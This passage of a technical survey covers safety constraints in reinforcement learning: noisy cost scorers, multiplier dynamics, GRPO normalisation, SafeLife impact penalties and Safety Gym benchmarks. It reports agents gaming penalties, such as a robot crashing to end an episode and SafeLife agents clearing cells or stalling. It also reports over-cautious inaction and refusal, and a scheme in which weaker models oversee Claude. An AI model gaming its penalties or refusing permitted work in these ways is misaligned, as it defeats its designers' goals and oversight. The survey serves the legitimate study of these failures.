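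Systematic error affects multipliers differently from random error. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) analysed the same clipped rule without sampling noise, and proved that if a scorer overstates the rate of some behaviour by b, a multiplier that settles between its floor and its cap holds the true rate at the limit minus b. Han then trained a small vision-language model with a limit of 10 per cent on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required an impossible true refusal rate of minus 6 per cent. The refusal multiplier rose to 2.8 by the end of the run, although a separate judge counted only 2 per cent of harmless requests as refused. If a multiplier stays above zero, a developer could test whether noise or bias is responsible by enlarging the batches, which should lower the multiplier only if noise is the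 cause.

Some update rules make the asymmetry much worse. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to finish each trip within a narrow range of charge. The penalty multiplier rises after any batch that contains a violation and falls only after a batch with none. Each batch had 48 simulated trips, so even a policy that met the target failure rate of 1 per cent would have at least one failure in about 38 per cent of batches. The multiplier stayed near its cap of 350 through most of training and decayed in only one of four runs. In a sweep on one random seed, the share of trips that met the requirement rose from 39.8 per cent at a penalty weight of 100 to 79.7 per cent at 350, then fell to 49.2 per cent at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues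 attribute the fall to the variance that large penalties add to the updates.

### Dividing reward and cost by the same number

If each answer's combined score is S = R − λC, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from it and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ_S. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this division changes the weights. When each component is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the cost has an effective weight of λσ_C/σ_S rather than λ, and the reward has one of σ_R/σ_S rather than 1. For example, if rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost doesn't vary, the reward's effective weight is 0.5/0.5, or 1.00. Adding cost noise with a standard deviation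 of 1, unrelated to the reward, at λ = 1 raises the combined score's standard deviation to √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12, and lowers the reward's effective weight to 0.45. At λ = 3, the reward's effective weight would be 0.16.

The noise has no preferred direction, so this is not a bias in the ordinary sense. Within one group, the division also preserves the ratio between reward and cost set by λ. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about GRPO with several rewards, where the divisor rescales the whole group's update but preserves the rewards' relative weights. The distortion appears when training combines different prompts. If a harm classifier is erratic on medical questions and steady on arithmetic, the task reward counts for less than half as much on the medical questions, so the model is slower to learn how to answer them. GRPO also usually includes a separate term that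 pulls the model back towards its starting point, and the division does not shrink that term.

Girgis and colleagues' main theorem describes what happens when a multiplier changes. Let N_R and N_C be the directions in which the reward alone and the cost alone would move the policy. With a weight λ_R on the reward, the update before division is D = λ_R N_R − λN_C. As λ increases, the update after division changes at the rate

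−N_C/σ_S + D × Cov(S, C)/σ_S³

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against the cost. The second term exists only because σ_S depends on λ, and it rescales everything in D, including the task reward and any other constraints. When the cost is pure noise, Cov(S, C) is negative, so raising the multiplier shrinks the part of the update that comes from the task reward.

Han found a case in which dividing by the group's standard deviation completely cancels the multiplier's effect. On harmful prompts, the base reward was already 1 minus the harm score p, so subtracting a penalty of λp gave a combined score of 1 − (1 + λ)p. The division then cancels the factor 1 + λ. In three runs, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing the share of harmful answers, which was 10.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent when there was no limit.

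### Standardising each component first

To fix this, Girgis and colleagues' method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately within the group before combining them using the multipliers. Each component's effective weight then equals the weight set during training. Because the method makes the weights sum to 1, raising one still leaves less for the others, but the weights no longer affect each other through a shared divisor.

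The first comparison of the two orders used a simulated 10 × 10 grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and 20 per cent of the tiles were lava. Its battery lost 5 per cent of its charge per step, and the agent could recharge it by standing still. The limits were 1 per cent each for stepping on lava and for letting the battery run below a tenth of its charge. With a shared divisor, the agent brought both violation rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier. With separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards the limits, and results varied less across five random seeds.

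In another run with a looser battery limit, the effective weights under the shared divisor jumped whenever violations rose, and the agent often failed to reach the goal. In tests with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits almost to their minimum under the shared divisor. Separate standardisation gave gradual control, and the agent reached the goal more often.

The rescaling formula suggests why such a small weight had such a large effect. The agent made its attempts in groups of eight. If all eight reach the goal, or none do, the rewards are tied and only the lava cost varies. Then σ_S equals λσ_C, and the effective weight of lava is 1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. Such ties should be common early in training, when few attempts succeed, and again late, when nearly all do. Noise in a cost would get the same full weight whenever rewards are tied. (The lava detector itself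 was exact, so none of the excess caution in this experiment came from measurement error.)

The second test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. Girgis and colleagues set a 99 per cent target for avoiding at-fault collisions, for staying within the drivable area and for driving in the right direction. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. In the third test, models solved grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was for *short* answers, and the constraints required correctness, the right format and a whole-number answer.

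| Test | Measure | Shared divisor | Separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes | Overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, real scenes | Staying in the drivable area | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| Driving, real scenes | Progress | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | Overall score | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answers | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | Correct answers | 75.1% | 80.2% |
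| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Correct answers | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Average length in tokens | 120 | 257 |

In these two tests the shared divisor made the models less careful, the opposite of its effect in the grid. The multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the driving reward fell close to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and never met the target. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whichever component varies most, but ties could also cause it. If all the attempts in a group stay within the drivable area, or all leave it, only the reward varies, and it gets full weight however small its multiplier is. Similarly, a capable model may get every answer in a group right, while the length of its answers nearly always varies. A shared divisor can therefore make a model either too cautious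 or too careless, depending on which component varies within the groups.

PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that uses a learned critic instead of groups, scored higher than separate standardisation on the synthetic driving scenes, with 0.536. It also got slightly more answers right with the largest model (89.1 per cent), but fewer with the two smaller models (60.4 and 64.2 per cent). The driving and mathematics figures don't include a measure of spread across repeated runs.

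### When the cost is mostly noise

Separate standardisation gives every cost a standard deviation of 1, even one that is pure noise, which can be worse than the problem it solves. The weights below are for the earlier example, in which rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 1 and the cost is pure noise.

| Standard deviation of the cost noise | Shared divisor: weight of reward | Shared divisor: weight of noise | Separate: weight of reward | Separate: weight of noise |
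|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Standardising the reward and cost separately reduces the noise relative to the reward if the cost varies more than the reward, and amplifies it if the cost varies less. In the first row, this makes the noise five times as strong. The exception is a group with tied rewards, where a shared divisor gives the noise full weight and separate standardisation limits its weight to λ.

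Separate standardisation especially enlarges the penalties for rare false alarms. Suppose a detector flags only one answer out of 16, and does so wrongly. After separate standardisation, that answer's penalty is √15, or about 3.9, times the cost's weight. With the shared divisor and the numbers above, the penalty would be about 1.7. If false alarms hit answers at random, they still cancel out on average, but each one moves the policy further.

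The problem should get worse as training succeeds. Early on, answers differ in how harmful they are, and the detector's error is a small part of the variation. Once the model has stopped giving harmful answers, nearly all the remaining variation is error, and standardisation scales it up until it is as large as the real differences were. A multiplier that fell to zero would remove this noise, but noisy costs can hold a multiplier above zero, and the weights in Constrained GRPO are always positive.

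Girgis and colleagues did not add noise to any cost, so their results do not show how large this effect is. There is related evidence on rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the variance of the gradient estimate a lower bound that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved the quality and diversity of a model's answers when the reward was noisy and finely graded, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

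Leaving out the division has its own risks when there are several rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the right format 76 per cent of the time with ordinary GRPO and 81 per cent when each reward was standardised separately. Without the division, it never did. There is also weak evidence against separate standardisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of failed training runs, describes four attempts at it, none of which beat the existing baseline. The account attributes two of the failures to minor signals that diluted the main one, but another attempt failed because it ran out of memory.

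*SafeDojo* (2026) has since adopted Constrained GRPO's approach for training robot-control models. Han's experiments are the best test of the approach with an inaccurate scorer, although the scorer's errors were mainly systematic. With Constrained GRPO and the raw scores, 7.6 per cent of answers to held-out prompts were harmful over three runs, compared with 8.9 per cent for standard GRPO without a limit. Han then used labelled answers to training prompts to fit a correction to the scores. Applying the correction to both the penalty and the cost used to update the multiplier reduced the share of harmful answers to 4.8 per cent.

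## Side-effect penalties tested in simulated worlds

Much of the evidence on impact penalties in worlds that change on their own comes from SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The game tests whether an agent can finish a job without damaging things that earn it no reward.

The game takes place on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Removing one cell can therefore make a pattern collapse or spread. The agent moves around and can add or remove a living cell next to it. In creation tasks it earns 3 points for each new living cell on a blue square, and in removal tasks it earns 1 point for each red cell it clears. It loses those points if the work comes undone, and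 it earns 1 more point for reaching the exit.

Green patterns correspond to the office robot's vases. They give no reward, often block the agent's path, and break easily. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which randomly create living cells next to themselves at every step, filling the area with flickering yellow patterns. If the agent disturbs a yellow pattern, a new one soon replaces it, unless the agent has also destroyed the spawner.

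Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty compares each state with the starting state. The agent loses λ for each cell that departs from its starting value and regains λ for resetting one. The agent's own cell and the goal cells don't count. Partnership on AI, the non-profit organisation where both worked, wrote "This is not a good way to measure side effects!" when it announced the game. But the penalty is easy to compute, and it gave later methods a baseline. It also counts changed cells exactly, so any noise comes from the world rather than from a faulty detector.

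A separate safety score, which the agent never sees in training, compares the board at the end with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because spawners are random, each version is averaged over 1,000 consecutive boards to show how often each square holds each kind of cell. The score measures how far cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. The main score covers green cells, and a second covers yellow ones. Zero means no damage, although chance alone produces about 0.1 for yellow cells.

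### Still levels and random levels

Wainwright and Eckersley trained one agent for each task and penalty weight, then ran each agent ten times on each of 100 fixed levels. In the results below, performance is the share of the possible task reward that the agent earned, and damage is the score for green cells as a share of the maximum score.

| Task | λ | Performance, still levels | Damage, still levels | Performance, with spawners | Damage, with spawners |
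|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Creation | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Creation | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Creation | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Removal | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In still levels, the penalty worked roughly as its designers intended. For creation, a weight of 1.0 cut damage from 0.35 to 0.21, while performance fell only from 0.48 to 0.42. In levels with spawners, the same weight lowered performance three times as much and barely reduced the damage. At a weight of 1.5, agents in spawner levels did almost nothing, whereas agents in still levels kept more than half of their performance even at 2.0.

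We can check whether the agents became more careful or only less active by dividing damage by performance. In still creation levels, this ratio fell from 0.73 without a penalty to 0.50 at λ = 1.0, but in creation levels with spawners it rose from 0.56 to 0.79. In removal levels, it fell from 0.36 to 0.27 without spawners and only from 0.37 to 0.34 with them. So in levels with spawners, the agents did less work and were about as careless as before, or more so. The ratio is crude because a slower agent has more time to break things. A second training run at the same penalty weight might also have given different numbers.

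The green score also did not capture the worst damage, which was to the yellow patterns. In removal levels with spawners, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 raised yellow damage from 0.09, the level of chance, to 0.91. The penalty gave the agent a reason to clear away newly created cells, because this brought the board closer to its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley note that such an agent would rather destroy a spawner than let it create new patterns. Yellow damage was still 0.87 at λ = 1.0 and fell to 0.11 only at λ = 1.5, when the agent had largely stopped attempting the task.

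The penalty gave its worst results on navigation levels, where the agent only has to reach the exit. These levels contain both spawners and green patterns that oscillate by themselves. A penalty weight of λ = 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64.0 to 6.7 per cent, while damage barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.65. At λ = 0.2, the agent completed 3.4 per cent of levels and damage was 0.75. The exit is worth 1 point, so at λ = 0.1 ten changed cells cancel it. The task was also easily disrupted even without the penalty, because the agents had no memory and often got caught in loops in front of obstacles. Penalised agents stayed in each level about twice as long, which gave them more time to damage the green patterns.

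### Noise or natural change?

Wainwright and Eckersley give two reasons for the poor results with spawners. The first is that the penalty produces large negative rewards soon after each level begins, which discourages agents from starting new levels. The second is that "the seeming randomness of the penalty drowns out the positive reward signal". *SafeLife*, a later benchmark page from Partnership on AI, similarly warns that the "noisy signal" from constantly changing patterns may overwhelm an agent. Only the second reason concerns random error, since the first describes a systematic penalty for changes the agent didn't cause.

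An invented example shows how one spawner can produce both. Suppose it stands in an enclosure of 40 cells, all dead at the start, and that on average half of them are alive once the flickering has settled. By then, about 20 cells have departed from their starting state, so the agent has lost about 10 points at λ = 0.5. Clearing a red cell earns it 1 point. Once the flickering has settled, the number of living cells only fluctuates. If the agent regains λ points whenever a cell reverts, even by itself, the average penalty per step is now zero. But if the cells flicker independently, the penalty still varies from step to step with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which is more than the reward for clearing two red cells.

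An agent incurs the initial 10-point penalty each time it enters a new level. It can avoid the next one by not finishing its current level, so the penalty depends on its behaviour and can change which policy is best. The later fluctuations are close to pure random error and could slow learning in the ways the theory predicts. Adding spawners to a level introduces both the initial penalty and the fluctuations, so comparing still and random levels can't separate their effects.

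One row of results suggests that the agent was responding to the average penalty for entering a new level. In removal levels with spawners, the agent trained at λ = 0.5 still earned 70 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 76 per cent without a penalty, but its average time in a level rose from 131 steps to 988 of the 1,000 allowed. If noise had drowned out the reward, the agent should have been bad at removing red cells, but it did most of that task and then stayed in the level. Staying to clear yellow cells is a sensible response to the average penalty, because it avoids the penalty for entering a new level. At λ = 1.0 performance collapsed, which could be due to the noise, the average penalty or simply too heavy a weight. A cleaner test would subtract the expected natural change from the penalty and leave only the fluctuations.

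### No useful middle range

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by Weights & Biases, a company that makes experiment-tracking software, describes a later and finer sweep over penalty weights. In removal levels with spawners, the weight hardly mattered as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher weights side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent had stopped attempting the task. No weight in between made the agent both useful and safe, and over part of that range both performance and safety got worse.

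An abrupt collapse doesn't require noise. If clearing red cells is worthwhile at one penalty weight and a loss at a slightly higher one, even a learner with perfect information will stop abruptly. The stretch where safety got worse is harder to explain by weight alone. A learner that always found the best policy would never cause more penalised change at a higher weight than at a lower one, because the policy that caused more change would have been the better choice at the lower weight too. Either the agents were failing to learn, possibly because of noise, or they were reducing the change that the penalty counts, across nearly every kind of cell, while doing more damage to the green patterns that the safety score measures.

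The trade-off in creation levels was smoother but no better. Weights & Biases used a combined score,

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1,000) − 200 × side effects

which gives zero to an agent that does nothing. Every creation agent in the sweep scored below zero. According to Partnership on AI, people with some practice reach the low to mid 90s, so the levels themselves permit safe and effective play. In navigation, larger weights did tend to reduce side effects, unlike in the 2019 results, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

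Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) tested the same kind of penalty at a weight of 0.3 in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. The agent coped in still levels and in creation levels with moving patterns. In removal levels with moving patterns, it never learned to solve the task, and it caused very few side effects because it did so little. That weight was slightly below the one at which performance on removal levels collapsed in the Weights & Biases sweep, so the threshold evidently depends on details of the training.

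Miret and colleagues' alternative keeps the side-effect signal out of the task reward. A second agent learns only to avoid side effects, and the main agent's training includes a term that pulls its action probabilities towards those of the safe agent. The main agent then learned the removal task, even when the safe agent had trained only on creation in still levels. This result is consistent with a fluctuating penalty in the reward having caused the trouble, but a gentler penalty could also explain it, because they didn't match the strength of the two methods.

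### A penalty that leaves out natural change

Attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, should handle spawners much better. Its estimates for acting and for doing nothing start from the same board, so the spawners' upcoming activity affects both and largely cancels out. Each estimate is also an average over possible futures, so the penalty doesn't depend on which cells happen to turn on.

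Turner and colleagues tested their neural-network version of the penalty in four kinds of SafeLife level. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a network produced by compressing pictures of the board into one number. The side effects below are relative to those of an agent trained without a penalty.

| Levels | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creation with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Creation, still, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
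| Creation, still, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removal, still | About 75% | About the same |

They also trained agents with a starting-state penalty. In all three kinds of still level, these agents earned less reward than agents with the learned penalty. They did well on side effects, though, and in two of the three kinds they did better than the agents with the learned penalty. In levels with spawners, they usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. Wainwright and Eckersley had seen this collapse in single agents, and here it occurred across several sets of levels and random seeds. A penalty that leaves out natural change avoided it in the same levels.

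This penalty excludes both natural change and random fluctuation, however, so we can't tell from its success which of them did the damage. The comparison is also limited because Turner and colleagues scored agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight per set, and because agents in the spawner levels had first practised on still ones. They suggest that the penalty may also have guided agents to learn more efficiently, which could explain why penalised agents earned more reward than unpenalised ones in the spawner levels.

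The learned penalty could still stop an agent from acting. When Turner and colleagues tested different weights, agents became more conservative at a final λ of 0.5, five times the default, and stopped moving entirely as it rose further. These tests used still levels, so spawners can't be responsible. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that when side effects are penalised too heavily, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to escape the penalty, which is why they raised the weight gradually. The false penalties that come from taking absolute values might also have contributed.

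Two other results from the sweep may involve noise. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the reverse of what Turner and colleagues had found in small worlds. When the auxiliary goal was compressed to one number, reward fell as the agents trained on more levels. Turner and colleagues suspected that one number couldn't represent so many levels, which would make the auxiliary goal noisier and the penalty less meaningful. This explanation remains a guess because they didn't measure the errors in the estimates.

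### When every action changes everything

A more general argument that impact penalties lead to inaction applies even to agents that learn perfectly. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that small disturbances grow into large ones. After some time, the world in which a robot moved its arm differs in many details from the world in which it stood still. A penalty that compares the two worlds will be large for moving the arm and for nearly everything else the robot could do, but zero for standing still, because that is the reference.

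Suppose a game board has a chaotic region of 100 cells, 30 per cent of which are alive at any time. If the agent does anything at all, the region develops differently from the way it would have otherwise, and in the end about 42 cells will differ between the two versions (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 100). A careful route to the goal earns 10 points. A shortcut earns 12 but breaks a green pattern of six cells. With a penalty of λ per differing cell, the three options are worth

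- 0 for doing nothing
- 10 − 42λ for the careful route
- 12 − 48λ for the shortcut

The careful route beats the shortcut only if the penalty weight λ is above 0.33, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.24, so no weight makes it the best choice. The agent takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.25 and does nothing when λ is above that. If the penalty left out the 42 chaotic cells, the agent would take the careful route at any weight above 0.33.

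The problem in this example comes from a systematic penalty on every action but not on inaction, rather than from random variation. SafeLife's starting-state penalty also penalizes an idle agent for what the spawners do, so the poor results there don't directly test the argument.

Lindner and colleagues add that the harm depends on which actions trigger the chaos. A heavy penalty does little harm if only unusual actions trigger it, such as firing a weapon, but the agent can't work normally if ordinary movement does. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting consequences, because an agent with a better model of the world can predict more of the differences each action makes.

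One reply is to compare probabilities rather than single histories. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the robot moves its arm, moving it has no impact by this measure, even if it changes the storm's date. Lindner and colleagues recommend this approach, which they trace to work by Armstrong and Levinstein. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet built an impact penalty on it. SafeLife's safety score does something similar with its 1,000 boards per version, but Wainwright and Eckersley considered such full simulations appropriate for scoring but not for training.

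The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) also argues that only predictable effects should count. Lifting a finger now might alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, but nobody would call that a side effect of lifting the finger. This approach works well for agents with a modest ability to predict, but less well for the very capable agents that Lindner and colleagues have in mind, because they can predict more of what they cause. Measuring only large-scale features of the world doesn't solve the problem either. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI's actions shift the Earth very slightly, and over a billion years this moves the planets far from where they would have been. Measured by displaced mass, that is a much larger effect than the death of every human.

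A deviation measure therefore has to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and no value of λ corrects this.

### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of reference state can distort behaviour even without chaos or noise. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three reference states in small grid worlds: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in the last step only, called *stepwise inaction*. They combined each with three measures of deviation.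 The simplest, unreachability, is how hard it is to get from the current state back to the reference state. *Relative reachability* is the average reduction, compared with the reference state, in how easily the agent can reach all other states. The third measure is attainable utility.

In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. The same fault led SafeLife agents to clear away yellow cells. Agents without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone. Because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, the unreachability penalty was the same for every action and did no harm here.

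The second world has a vase on a belt, which will fall off and break unless the agent rescues it. With the inaction reference, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In the third world, a careless agent pushes the box into a corner. Unreachability failed there with every reference state, because it gives any irreversible push the same maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests when combined with stepwise inaction.

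Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden performance, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures. Noise can't explain them either, because the program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. The failures were purely systematic errors, and a better reference state removed them.

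Stepwise inaction also has faults. Wainwright and Eckersley describe a driving agent for which letting go of the wheel counts as the least disruptive action. Lindner and colleagues argue that stepwise inaction also has the chaos problem, because a single action is enough to change the course of a chaotic world.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly give further examples of accurate penalties that still distort behaviour. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built grid worlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a world with an empty vat on the shortest path to the goal, a side-effect penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a variant with a person trapped in the vat, the same penalty cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%.

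The unpenalised agent rescued the trapped person only because it smashed the vat to reach the goal faster. The penalty correctly penalised breaking the vat, but this removed the useful effect along with the harmful one. Adding a separate reward for helping the trapped person brought rescues back to 0.998 with the penalty still in place, and the agent continued to leave empty vats alone.

Agents can also avoid a heavy penalty by means other than inaction. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a target, with a penalty on acceleration. A penalty of 0.0001 lowered average acceleration by up to 12 per cent and left final performance about the same, though it slowed early learning. With a larger penalty, the robot learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and so stopped the penalties. This isn't an impact penalty,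 and nothing suggests that it was noisy. The result resembles that of the SafeLife agents that avoided starting new levels, except that the robot avoided the penalty by doing something unsafe.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses how to choose the penalty weight λ. The method adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. Several overseer models score each possible action, and the penalty adds up how far these scores are from those of a designated safe action. The weight rises after each violation and falls slightly after each step without one, so violations should settle at a target rate. The method applies when the agent picks an action, not during training, so a run of bad readings can't teach the agent to avoid anything permanently.

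The test used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Setting | Steps with violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
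| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

There was a useful middle range here, unlike in the SafeLife sweep. The loosest target removed about two fifths of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, although reward varied by 7 or 8 points between runs. The violation counts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from an independent check.

Overman and Bayati also proved what happens when the feedback about violations contains zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ. With probability 1 − δ, the noise adds at most

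σ√(2 log(1/δ) / (t + 1))

to the bound on the average violation rate after step t. For σ = 0.2 and a 95 per cent probability, that is about 5 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.5 after 10,000. Errors in the overseers' scores are a different matter, because they can make a harmful action look more like the safe one, and the method then needs a higher λ to rule it out. The guarantee also covers violations only. It rests on the fact that a high enough λ always forces the agent back to the safe action, and an agent that never did anything else would satisfy it perfectly.

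## Cost limits tested in simulated robot control

The SafeLife agents received a fixed penalty for each change they made. Tests that instead limit a separately counted cost often use simulated robots. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, a robot moves around an arena full of obstacles. The simplest robot is a point that drives and turns, and the most complex, Doggo, has four legs and 12 joints. In Goal tasks the robot has to reach a marked spot, in Push tasks it has to move a box there, and in Button tasks it has to touch whichever button is highlighted. It earns a small reward for getting closer and a large one for succeeding, and then a new target appears. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

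The simulator places the obstacles at random for each episode, often in the robot's path, and the robot senses them only coarsely. Hitting one adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot, so the robot can earn more reward by avoiding obstacles less.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this suite with more robots and tasks. Its obstacles include fragile vases that the robot must not touch or move. In its Velocity tasks, the robot earns reward for running but must keep to a speed limit. A task's name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty, so in CarButton2 a wheeled car presses buttons at difficulty level 2. Since the simulator counts costs exactly, any noise comes from the random layouts, the robot's varying behaviour and critics that predict future costs badly.

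### The standard training loop

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* sets out the usual procedure. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the program records rewards and costs separately.
2. One critic learns to predict future reward, and another learns to predict future cost.
3. The program makes actions more probable if they earned more reward than the first critic predicted, and less probable if they incurred more cost than the second predicted. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost part.
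4. The program compares the average cost per episode with the limit, then raises or lowers λ.

Some versions swap the last two steps. The two critics are separate because λ can change quickly. If a single critic predicted reward minus λ times cost, every change in λ would make its predictions out of date.

The cost critic learns partly from its own predictions. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

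c + γQ_C(next state, next action)

where c is the cost just incurred, γ is the discount factor and Q_C is the critic's current estimate of future cost. An error about one situation therefore spreads to the situations that lead to it.

Noise can affect this loop in two places. A batch whose costs are high by chance raises λ, which makes the robot more cautious about everything. An error in the cost critic makes the robot too cautious, or not cautious enough, about particular actions.

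### Why rare violations are hard to count

Suppose an episode counts as a violation if the robot breaks anything at all, and that this happens in 1 per cent of episodes. The estimated rate from N episodes has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true rate. For 100 episodes, that is 0.995 percentage points, about as large as the rate itself. Roughly 37 per cent of batches contain no violation, another 37 per cent contain one, and 26 per cent contain two or more.

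If the robot's violation rate and the limit are both 1 per cent, the multiplier should stay constant, but it falls after 37 per cent of batches and rises after 26 per cent. A robot that violates twice as often as allowed still completes 13 per cent of batches without a violation.

A designer needs about 9,900 episodes per estimate to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the violation rate. That number grows as the robot improves, because halving the violation rate roughly doubles it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a similar result for the policy update. Under its assumptions, the variance of the update, relative to the squared size of the true update, grows in proportion to 1/(pN).

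Costs in Safety Gym are usually more frequent than this, but they vary a lot between episodes. In an experiment with a wheeled car in *Saute RL* (2022), an unconstrained agent had an average cost of about 20 per episode, but one in ten episodes had a cost of 52 or more.

### Lost reward in the benchmark results

Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained methods on 26 tasks, with a limit of 25 cost points per episode. They compared these methods with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that ignores costs. The table gives rewards as a share of PPO's reward and costs as a multiple of the limit.

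| Task | PPO's cost | Constrained methods: reward | Constrained methods: cost | Methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 16.1 | −19% to 8% | 0.4 to 5.5 | 2 of 8 |
| RacecarButton1 | 13.7 | −16% to 2% | 1.2 to 5.2 | 0 of 8 |
| PointButton1 | 6.1 | 0% to 27% | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1 of 8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2.3 | 0% to 30% | 0 to 2.1 | 6 of 8 |
| AntVelocity | 38.3 | 38% to 55% | 0.2 to 0.9 | 8 of 8 |

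On the button tasks for the two cars, every constrained method lost nearly all of the reward. These methods were much safer than PPO, but most still broke the cost limit, even though a robot that presses almost no buttons should be able to avoid danger altogether.

Ji and colleagues observed that results fluctuated more in tasks with more randomness. Methods differed widely in performance on the navigation tasks, which have random layouts, but all did about equally well on the Velocity tasks. This fits the idea that noise harms learning, but button tasks are also harder to do safely, so comparing tasks can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of difficulty.

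On DoggoGoal1, three methods ended with no cost and at most 5 per cent of PPO's reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) earned 30 per cent with a cost of half the limit, so the limit did not require the others to give up so much reward. CPO chooses each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, and it has no multiplier that builds up over time.

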